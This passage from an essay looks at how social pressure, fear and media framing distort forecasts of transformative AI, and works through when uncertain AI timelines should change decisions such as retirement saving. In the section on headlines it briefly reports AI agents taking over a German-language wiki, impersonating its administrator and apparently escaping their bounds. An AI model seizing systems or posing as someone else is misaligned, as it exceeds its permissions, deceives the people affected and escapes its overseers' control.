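One explanation for complacency is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people misjudge what others believe because everyone is hiding the same doubts. Each person is uneasy but tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so they all see calm faces and conclude that nobody else is worried. An office where everyone privately worries about AI could therefore look as if nobody does.

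Later research supports the general effect, with exceptions. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, and less than 53% in groups. But *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that didn't find the effect in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of other bystanders could even make people more likely to step in. It also cites a study of security footage in which somebody intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

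Bystanders can have a high overall rate of intervention even if the presence of others makes each person hesitate. If five onlookers each have an independent 40% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 92% of the time. AI seems more like the smoke-filled room in the bystander experiments than like a street fight, because people still disagree about whether there is an emergency.

Other people's behaviour can also encourage action. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, a 2016 experiment with 150 people, participants were less likely to leave during a fire alarm if a bystander stayed and more likely if the bystander left.

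### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People still leave when they hear an alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks signs of AGI will always be more like smoke, and people will be able to argue about each of them until AGI arrives.

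One of his reasons is that inventions can seem far away even to their inventors. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was 50 years off. Another is that the most knowledgeable team determines when an invention arrives, while everyone else judges by what they know. He also points out that researchers at the frontier always find their work difficult, so they can infer little from the difficulty about how much easier the work will be with the tools available five years later.

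Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named putting away dishes without breaking any, and the other named scoring 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a program had reached about 70%. Programs passed 90% in 2019, so the researcher's two-year prediction seems to have been only narrowly right. The silence mattered most to Yudkowsky because it suggested to him that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from a model of how AI would progress.

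One reader replied with the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of remaining rolls is 20. A forecaster can therefore keep predicting "decades" until just before the event without making a mistake. Wright's remark is also a selected example, since people rarely repeat the wrong predictions of inventors who never succeeded.

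In the most detailed reply, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) agrees that people hide their fear, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem, because people often ignore those too. In Leytem and Stark (2016), *The Role of Social Influence on How Residence Hall Inhabitants Respond*, a quarter of students in residence halls reported ignoring fire alarms. Grace thinks alarms mostly work in other ways, such as waking people up or giving them an excuse to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgment.

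She argues that people usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence and discussion build up. Somebody asks whether anyone else smells smoke, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. A few scientists worried about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, before others agreed to discuss limits at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Concern about the ozone layer also began with a small group. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the group's hypothesis, and several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible.

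Grace also questions whether the groups in such experiments are the ones making the mistake. People alone may be too nervous, and embarrassment in a group may stop them from taking pointless precautions. The smoke experiment can't settle this, because the researchers chose a situation in which reporting the smoke was clearly sensible.

Events since 2017 fit her account better in one respect. Forecasters, company leaders and government advisers now discuss the possibility of AGI within a few years, and no single event made this acceptable. But Yudkowsky seems right that no sign will convince everyone. After METR's November findings, some experts expected a SAR in 2027 and others doubted that AI had sped up research by much. A reader who waits for experts to agree before acting may therefore never act. Following the evidence lets her change her mind gradually.

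### Warnings that come to nothing

Missed dates make it easier to dismiss the next warning. After the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in December 2025, The Independent reported that a "doom timeline" had been delayed. The article accurately quoted Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his new estimate was "around 2030". It also gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. The Project has since moved its dates earlier, so someone who read only that story would now be wrong about what it expects.

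Researchers disagree about the size of the *cry-wolf effect*, in which false alarms make people less willing to act. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that tornadoes in the United States killed 12–29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed over 4,000 residents of the southeastern states in 2019 and found no relationship between a county's false alarms and whether people said they took shelter. Residents also had little idea how often their local warnings were false. The 2009 study used recorded casualties rather than people's accounts of their own behavior, but places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways.

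About three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms at the time of the survey. Sheltering can still make sense, because it takes little effort and about one warning in four is followed by a tornado.

AI warnings come from many people with different track records. A blogger's failed prediction of AGI by 2020 is a reason to trust that blogger less, but a much weaker reason to doubt METR, unless METR used the same method. People who say "they've been predicting this for years" often count the worst forecasters' failures against the best forecasters' claims.

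Experts may understate what they believe to avoid raising a false alarm. A scientist who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen could be ridiculed, while one who predicts too little change has usually made the same mistake as many colleagues. In a 2013 review of past climate predictions, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues concluded that scientists had tended to underestimate change, partly because scientists value restraint. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

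Fear of ridicule probably doesn't explain most long AI timelines. AI Impacts doesn't publish its survey respondents' names, so they have little reason to fear embarrassment, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was still 2042. Social pressure could have influenced their beliefs before the survey, but many do seem to expect a long wait.

### What early 2020 can teach

People who warn about AI often compare the present to February 2020, when only a few people were preparing for COVID-19. Taiwan had been checking passengers arriving from Wuhan since 31 December. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and by mid-February some technology investors had stopped shaking hands. But American share prices reached a record high on 19 February. On 28 February, the blogger Jacob Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, which used Latané and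 Darley's experiment to explain why so few people were preparing.

Good forecasters also underestimated how fast COVID-19 would spread. On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, as Scott Alexander reported in *A Failure, But Not of Prediction* (2020). The WHO counted 234,073 cases on 20 March.

By 20 February 2020, the WHO had counted about 75,700 COVID-19 cases, nearly all of them in China, where growth was slowing. Only about 1,100 were elsewhere, but that number grew to more than 150,000 within a month, doubling roughly every four days. Anyone who extrapolated from the total would have missed the exponential growth outside China. AI could produce a similar surprise if it transforms research at a few companies while national statistics hardly change.

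However, people choose this example because the pandemic happened. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 before health authorities stopped it. The flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than many officials had feared, and the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014 killed over 11,000 people but hardly spread beyond West Africa. Someone who expected a global catastrophe each time would have been right about only one of these five outbreaks.

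The evidence in late February 2020 was also better than anything available for AI. Doctors could count infections, they knew roughly how dangerous the disease was, and epidemiologists had studied many earlier epidemics. Nobody can work out from a time horizon how many people will lose their jobs. The example shows that calm neighbours and a rising stock market are weak evidence of safety, but not that the people worried about AI are right.

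### Checks against complacency

A forecaster who gives a low probability can ask what she would expect to see by now if she were wrong. Suppose she gives TED-AI a 20% chance by the end of 2029, and in December 2026 she feels reassured because her workplace hasn't changed. The chance of her workplace looking normal at that point might be 90% if TED-AI is coming by the end of 2029 and 98% if it isn't. Her normal workplace should therefore lower her estimate only to about 19%. If she drops to 5% because of it, she is treating something she would expect in either case as strong evidence.

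She can also ask herself Yudkowsky's question and write down the least impressive thing she is confident AI won't do within two years. If AI does it in that time, she will know she was wrong. If she can't think of anything to write down, she should doubt any confident claim she makes about the next ten years.

To test for social pressure, she can ask herself whether she would give the same number if nobody she knows could hear it. She should write down her estimate before discussing it, then compare it with what she tells people. If she writes 20% but says "maybe 5%" at work, her colleagues will think she is less worried than she is, and she may be misjudging them in the same way. She could find out by asking them to write down their own numbers before anyone speaks.

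## Pressures toward panic

If the forecaster's colleagues were frightened instead of calm, they could push her estimate too high in the same way. She could also set it too high on her own, because some outcomes are easy to picture and some are so frightening that their probability hardly seems to matter.

### Availability and dread

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *availability heuristic*. In 1973, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants thought that most of them were more common in first place. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

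Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found similar errors in people's judgments about causes of death in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). Participants thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many. News coverage may be part of the reason. Barbara Combs and Slovic counted about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease in two American newspapers, although disease killed roughly 100 times as many people.

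Someone who reads a frightening article about AI and then subscribes to five AI newsletters will see many more frightening articles, whether or not anything has changed.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reports that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths. Laypeople also gave weight to whether a danger was new and hard to observe, and to what Slovic calls *dread*, which is strongest for dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed.

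Superhuman AI has nearly all of these features, so people would probably fear it even if it were very unlikely. That fear can be rational, because a person can reasonably consider losing control of the future worse than an equal number of deaths from ordinary causes. But dread reflects how bad an outcome would be, so it isn't evidence about whether the outcome will happen by 2028.

### When the probability stops mattering

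The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for focusing on a bad outcome and ignoring how likely it is. He relies partly on Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which people imagined facing either a $20 loss or a painful but harmless electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The table shows the median answers.

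| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability was 99 times as high, people were willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid the loss, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

In another of their experiments, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants, failed to reproduce this result. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment, but the failure is a reason not to rely too heavily on the theory that strong feelings make people insensitive to probability.

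Vague language makes the probability even easier to ignore. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, now a board member of OpenAI, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. A reader could take this to mean 5% or 40%. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

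Worrying about a 5% chance of catastrophe isn't probability neglect. The mistake is to react to 5% exactly as one would to 40%.

### When fear leads people into other dangers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated that driving the length of a typical nonstop flight was about 65 times as dangerous as flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that the switch to driving caused about 350 extra deaths on American roads by the end of 2001, more than the number of people on the four hijacked planes. In 2006, he compared the 12 months after the attacks with the previous five years and raised his estimate to about 1,500.

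Other researchers disagree about the size and cause of the increase. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for weather and other influences and concluded that as many as 2,300 deaths might be due to the attacks. Jenny Su and colleagues found no clear nationwide rise, but they did find more deaths and more drivers impaired by alcohol or drugs in the Northeast, which they argued were caused by stress. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied with a state-by-state analysis in which deaths rose more where people had more opportunity to drive. Some people probably died because they avoided planes, but the estimate of 1,500 is disputed.

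Fear of AI can lead to similar substitutions. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes many people in Silicon Valley trying to get rich as fast as possible because they fear AI will make their skills worthless and leave them in a "permanent underclass". Someone who drops out of training for this reason and puts her savings into a risky start-up accepts a high chance of an ordinary financial disaster to avoid a less certain one.

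### How groups amplify alarm

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how even sensible people can end up copying a mistake. In a simplified version of their model, each person has a private clue about whether a SAR is near, and each clue is right 70% of the time. People announce "near" or "far" in turn, knowing the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

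The first person follows her clue. The second follows his too, even if it conflicts with her answer, since the evidence is then evenly balanced. If both say "near", the third person should say "near" even if her own clue points to "far", because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third person's answer and so faces the same choice. The result is an *information cascade*, in which everyone from the third person on says "near" regardless of their own clues.

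The first two clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise the two answers cancel out and the process starts again. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 16%

If 100 people revealed their clues instead, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

In this model, a listener could hear 98 people agree and still have only two people's evidence. Real discussions of AI are less prone to this problem because forecasters publish their probabilities and reasons, so others can notice a weak argument.

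Timur Kuran and Sunstein described a related process, the *availability cascade*, in 1999. People repeat a frightening claim, the repetition makes it easier to recall and therefore more believable, so more people repeat it. Some go along only because expressing doubt would make them look ignorant or uncaring. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, where they think public fear went well beyond the evidence of harm. They also accept that such cascades can draw attention to real dangers that people had neglected.

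Discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Disagreement within the groups also shrank.

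A group can still be right to end up with a more extreme view than any member held before the discussion. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that moves them to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. When they share what they found, the combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so they should all move to 88%. If they all reached 60% by reading the same METR report, they should stay at 60%.

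Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world where many leading figures know each other well. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Christiano are married. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that a co-author of the Anthropic report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR now requires people in that position to withdraw from the work. These ties could create pressure to be kind to Anthropic as well as to sound alarmed.

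The philosopher Dan Williams observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that many people in the AI world now agree on three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and society will change radically soon after. In such a group, doubting any of these claims can look like a failure to take AI seriously, so alarm becomes a way to show that one understands the stakes. Williams is sympathetic to scepticism, but he thinks the usual sceptical arguments show at most that these people are wrong about speed and scale.

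It is hard to tell whether someone has changed their mind because of social pressure. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suspects that social pressure once led Cotra and Joe Carlsmith to give overly moderate estimates. The commenter notes that both later moved in the same direction as the general mood. But Cotra attributed her change mostly to more thinking and discussion, and good arguments could have moved the mood too.

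### Updates that all go one way

Tadepalli calls reactions to METR's November report "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions people who posted that the findings made them feel physically ill. Other evidence from the same month was less alarming, including OpenAI's report of only a small speed-up, which makes his complaint more convincing. Naam argues that between June and October, the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete at 80% success grew much more slowly than forecast by *AI 2027* or by extrapolating METR's trend.

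A forecaster who moved to 50% after METR's report should have lowered her estimate somewhat after OpenAI's. If she thought OpenAI's results were 0.7 times as likely if a SAR is close as if it is not, her estimate would fall to 41%. A small update is reasonable because only one company has to build a SAR, and Anthropic could be speeding up while OpenAI is not.

The best reply to Tadepalli is that everyone who reads the same surprising report should revise their views in the same direction, so a thousand people becoming more worried on the same day isn't suspicious in itself. Most recent surprises about AI capabilities have also been toward faster progress. By March, Cotra had found her January forecast too conservative, and Todd found in a review that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Someone who has repeatedly guessed too low should make some large upward revisions.

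The same community has also revised its forecasts toward slower progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps including an eight-hour time horizon by then, but that it hadn't happened. That December, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates. These revisions show that the community doesn't only become more alarmed, so Tadepalli's charge fits some reactions in November better than it fits the community's record over the previous two years.

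### From a forecast to a headline

The November forecasts also show how a careful estimate can become an alarming headline.

| Date | Claim | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR: Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before | – |
| 10 November | The AI Futures Project's title: it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 | The odds, and the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development |
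| 19 November | A Defense One headline: experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year | The odds, the assumption, and the experts who disagree |

The article under the second title does give the odds, which Lifland and colleagues put at 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028. The third headline, from Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, is accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the experts had given superintelligence a 3% chance, because "may" and "as soon as" don't specify a probability. A reader who sees only the headline can't tell that the forecasters consider it about as likely as not, or that METR measured something much narrower.

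ETV Bharat chose a less dramatic headline than some outlets, saying only that Anthropic is rapidly accelerating its development and attributing this to an outside group. But the article still describes Anthropic as about twice as fast as "a year ago", whereas METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

One forecast can support different headlines. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, lists his views in *My AI Opinions* because someone had misinterpreted them. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. An editor could truthfully write "*AI 2027* contributor says AGI could come by 2027" or "*AI 2027* contributor doubts AGI will arrive before 2034".

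News stories can also present old forecasts as new, which may leave readers too calm. In October 2026, Taylor Voss reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* a revision that Kokotajlo had supposedly made in January. By October, Kokotajlo had already moved his dates earlier again.

Single words can frighten people too. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Glyn Moody (2026) criticizes "rogue" as clickbait that treats software as a person and hides the real issues. He still takes the incidents seriously, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator. Readers who agree with him about the word can still want to know how those agents got out.

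### Warnings that go viral

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay viewed tens of millions of times on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before most people noticed COVID-19. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job, and that he expected other office workers to have the same experience soon. He cited METR's time horizons and advised readers to practise with AI every day, save money and be careful about taking on debt.

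Gary Marcus objected that Shumer gave no data to show that AI could build complex software without mistakes. He also complained that the essay didn't explain that METR's chart shows tasks AI completes only half the time, most of them programming tasks. These are good criticisms. Shumer also runs an AI company, and one programmer's experience is weak evidence about lawyers or accountants.

However, METR's next estimates showed that time horizons were still growing quickly, and most of Shumer's advice would be useful even if he turned out to be wrong. The comparison with February 2020 has been less accurate, because COVID-19 changed nearly everyone's life within weeks, but nine months after the essay, AI still hadn't had a large effect on overall employment.

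Another warning that month was an openly fictional scenario from Citrini, an investment research firm, in which AI agents disrupt the whole economy in 2028 and share prices fall. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #157*, it alarmed people so much that it seems to have pushed down actual share prices, although most shares other than those of credit card companies soon recovered. A scenario can give investors an argument they hadn't considered, but it contains no new observations of the world. The quick recovery suggests that much of the fall was an overreaction.

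### What surveys of worry measure

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Very few Americans name technology as the country's most important problem, so these figures don't show that half the country is panicking. The Pew question also doesn't cover likelihood or timing, so a parent worried about fake videos and a researcher worried about extinction would give the same answer.

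Psychologists who study "AI anxiety" often use a scale by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang that measures fear of learning to use AI, of losing one's job to it, of its misuse, and of humanlike machines. Someone could score high mainly because she is anxious about learning new software. The scale isn't a clinical test, and it can't show whether a fear is excessive, because that also depends on how dangerous AI is.

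In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophes, but it didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were still more worried about the immediate harms.

### When the predicted date passes

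The best-known study of failed predictions is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their assistants secretly joined the group. They reported that when the flood didn't come, members who had waited together became more eager to convert others. Festinger used his theory of cognitive dissonance to argue that people who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy found it easier to seek support for their belief than to admit they had been wrong.

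In 2025, Thomas Kelly challenged this account using newly opened archives. He found that the group had tried to win converts before the date and stopped afterwards, that Martin recanted, and that the group soon fell apart. He also found that the researchers had influenced events, including by inventing psychic messages, and that Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the study is poor evidence that a failed prediction makes believers more committed, and critics of AI forecasters have little reason to use it to predict how those forecasters will behave.

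AI forecasters faced a smaller version of this problem in August 2025, when many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Garrison Lovely's report for MIT Technology Review, published in Slovenian as *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, quotes two White House advisers who took recent events as proof that the doomers had been wrong. But hardly anyone had predicted AGI by that summer, so the advisers were calling the predictions wrong before the predicted dates had arrived.

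That June, a LessWrong post called *Consider chilling out in 2028* had suggested that emotional distress might be driving some of the predictions of doom from AI. It asked people worried about AI to decide in advance that, if the world still looked fine in 2028, they would stop and consider whether this was true.

Critics objected that most people with short timelines had never named 2028, and that many considered the early or middle 2030s most likely, so a quiet 2028 would be roughly what they expected. One critic thought it would be backwards to work frantically now and relax just as the danger approached. Defenders of the post replied that the public mostly hears about the earliest dates, through works such as *AI 2027*, so people who panicked because of them would have good reason to reconsider.

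The objection is weaker for anyone who now calls a SAR likely in 2027. But it still holds for someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and she shouldn't let critics claim she made a prediction that she didn't.

A forecast date that keeps moving into the future may be a sign of the problem the post describes, but it isn't proof. If the yearly chance is constant, the expected wait is always the same, as with the 20-sided die. But each year in which nothing happens should make a forecaster lower her estimate of that chance, so her expected wait should gradually get longer. If she has said "three years" for ten years, her forecast may rest on something other than evidence.

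Stating in advance what would count as failure makes it harder to reinterpret a prediction later. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists the abilities that Anthropic's prediction seems to imply, such as automating most white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of them by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have clearly failed, provided Anthropic's staff accept this reading.

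### Checks against panic

Before a forecaster raises her forecast in response to a report, she can ask whether she would have dismissed the opposite finding because of the same redactions or small sample. She can try this on METR's report and OpenAI's together, since they point in different directions.

When a headline alarms a reader, she can try to rewrite it to include the milestone, the probability, the deadline, any conditions and the date of the forecast. "Superintelligence may arrive next year" might become "in November 2026, one group gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028 if nobody slows development". If she can't fill in the probability, she has learned that someone is worried, but not how likely they think the event is.

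To check for probability neglect, a forecaster who sees a 40% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029 can list what she plans to do about it, and then what she would do if the chance were 4%. Some precautions, such as keeping an emergency fund, may belong on both lists. But if the lists are identical and include quitting her job, she is probably deciding out of fear of the outcome, without using the forecast.

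She can also wait. If her estimate rises from 20% to 45% after an evening of reading frightening posts, she should write down both numbers and her reasons, then estimate again a week later without looking at what she wrote. If her new estimate is 25% and she has seen no new evidence or arguments, most of the increase probably came from her mood that evening.

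## Deciding what to do with an uncertain forecast

If the forecaster still puts the chance of transformative AI at 25% a week later, she has to decide whether that is a reason to do anything differently. Often it isn't, because many decisions would be the same at 5% and at 50%. For those decisions, she can stop refining the estimate.

### Scoring actions in two worlds

Someone with an uncertain forecast can list the actions she might take, then score each one in a fast world, where transformative AI arrives within five years, and in a slow world, where it doesn't. The scores below are one imaginary person's guesses at how each action compares with carrying on as before.

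| Action | Fast world | Slow world | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build up six months of emergency savings | +2 | +1 | Spend the money |
| Learn to use AI well at work | +1 | +2 | Stop |
| Leave an office job to train as an electrician | +3 | −2 | Go back, probably at lower pay |
| Quit a degree one year before the end | +1 | −5 | Reapply, if the university allows it |
| Borrow heavily to travel | +2 | −6 | Impossible |

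If an action gains G in the fast world and loses L in the slow one, it is worth taking when the probability p of the fast world satisfies

p > L ÷ (L + G)

The threshold is 40% for retraining, 75% for borrowing and 83% for quitting the degree. The first two actions have no threshold because they help whether or not the extreme change happens. Planners call such choices *robust*, and she can make them without settling any argument about AI.

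If she thinks any estimate between 10% and 45% is defensible, retraining is the only decision on the list that a better forecast could change. Even then, taking an evening course in electrical work may be easier than improving the forecast. She would lose little if change turns out to be slow, and she would learn whether she likes the work.

The "fast" world in the two-world table lumps together futures in which she is dead, rich, or unemployed with bills to pay. Borrowing looks fine in the first two and terrible in the third. When the merits of an action depend on which of these happens, she has to split the fast world into separate cases.

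### Pausing retirement saving at thirty

A 30-year-old wonders whether to stop saving for retirement because AI might make her savings irrelevant. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar she saves now grows to 1.05³², or about $4.80, by the time she is 62. Let q be the chance that the money won't matter then, because she is dead or because everyone is rich. If money is equally useful to her at both ages, saving wins as long as

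(1 − q) × 4.8 > 1

which means that q has to exceed about 79% before spending the dollar now is better.

Here q is the probability that transformative AI arrives before she retires and makes her savings irrelevant, which can be much lower than the probability that it arrives at all. If she thinks it has a 70% chance of arriving by then, and that 40% of those futures would make her savings irrelevant, q is only 28%. Even if she thinks it has a 90% chance of arriving, her savings would have to be irrelevant in 88% of those futures for q to reach the threshold.

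The next table changes one assumption at a time. The calculations treat a dollar as worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much.

| Assumption | Threshold for q |
|---|---|
| Original example | 79% |
| Real return of 3% | 61% |
| She expects to live on twice as much in retirement as now | 58% |
| She expects to live on half as much | 90% |
| Her employer adds 50 cents to every dollar | 86% |
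| An AI boom brings returns of 10% in the futures where savings matter | 95% |

An AI boom has opposing effects. It raises returns, but it might also make her so rich that she hardly needs the extra money.

The diminishing value of money also means that she doesn't have to choose between saving normally and stopping. Suppose that without AI she would save 15% of her income and that she will have no other pension. On the same assumption about the value of a dollar, the best ratio of saving to spending is

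(15 ÷ 85) × (1 − q)

She should therefore save about 11% of her income if q is 28%, 8% if it is 50%, and nearly 4% if it is 79%. Saving is still worthwhile at 79% because the first few dollars she saves keep her out of poverty. A state pension would be a reason to save less.

Possible wage losses are a reason to save more. Suppose AI halves a worker's income in five years and she has to halve her spending. A dollar saved today would have grown to $1.28, and each dollar would do her twice as much good, so her savings would be as useful as $2.55 is now. A 40% chance of that future would justify saving the dollar even if money were useless in every other future. She would need to keep the money where she can withdraw it before she is 62.

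This need for cash has led some people to avoid pension accounts. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who wasn't paying into his 401(k), a US workplace pension, because he wanted his money within reach in case of a disaster. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (jefftk, 2024), Jeff Kaufman says he thinks people who expect upheaval often make a bad decision by avoiding these accounts. Savers in a Roth 401(k) pay tax on their contributions but not on the growth. They can later move the account into a Roth IRA, a personal pension, and withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty, though they may have to leave their employer first. The account also offers some protection in bankruptcy. Kaufman agrees, however, that these accounts don't suit money people will need soon.

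A short pause in saving does limited damage. If she would otherwise save the same amount every year until she is 62, skipping the first two years shrinks her final savings by 12%. She can make up the loss by saving 13% more in each of the remaining 30 years. Skipping the first ten years shrinks her final savings by 49%.

In a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the economist Allison Schrager considers four futures: AI that resembles electricity, AI that speeds up innovation itself, an AI bust, and extinction. She finds saving worthwhile in all but the last. In her most optimistic case, people live longer and so have more years of retirement to pay for. She says extinction shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement strategy, but she doesn't say how likely it would have to be before it should. The arithmetic supports her advice for most people and gives them a probability of extinction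 at which to reconsider.

Elon Musk thinks AI will create such abundance that retirement savings "won't matter", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton business school, objects that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everyone a share, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Someone who follows Musk's advice is betting both on the technology and on how governments and the owners of AI will distribute the gains.

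### What AI safety researchers do with their money

In November 2026, Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety about their savings. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises their answers.

| Person | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Continues |
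| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Continues |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about a decade ago |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | A disaster on the scale of COVID-19 is quite likely within five years without precautions | No change |

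The estimates don't predict whether people save for retirement. Yampolskiy told Business Insider that he would prefer not to be poor in the 0.1% of futures where he survives. That isn't a strong enough reason for the 30-year-old to save. A 0.1% chance of $4.80 is worth half a cent, so saving would make sense only if money were about 200 times as useful in retirement as it is now. Yampolskiy's saving makes more sense if much of his 99.9% risk falls late in the century, when he would already have used the money. Mowshowitz says that planning for retirement brings him and his family security and peace of mind, which he gets now even if AI later makes the savings worthless.

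Soares's 50% estimate for the next decade is below the 79% threshold, but his estimate for extinction before he retires must be higher, and he could also count futures in which nobody needs savings. Still, he says of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable," in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. If he is wrong, he will have missed the ten years in which his savings had the longest to grow.

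Gleave's plan is the easiest to defend. He worries that AI will make it hard for him to earn a living, so he saves more and has put some of his money into companies that should profit from AI, including the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix. About half of his money stays in broad global share indexes. Dagens PS quotes him as saying that if AI disappoints, he will lose money on the shares but have many more years of wages to make it back. His AI shares are a *hedge*, an investment that pays off when another part of one's life goes badly.

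The same shares could be a poor hedge for somebody else. An engineer at an AI company could lose her job and her investments in the same crash. AI could also transform the economy while the companies she picked lose to competitors. A translator or an accountant has a better reason to copy Gleave, though broad index funds would already give them some exposure to AI companies.

### Degrees, debts and children

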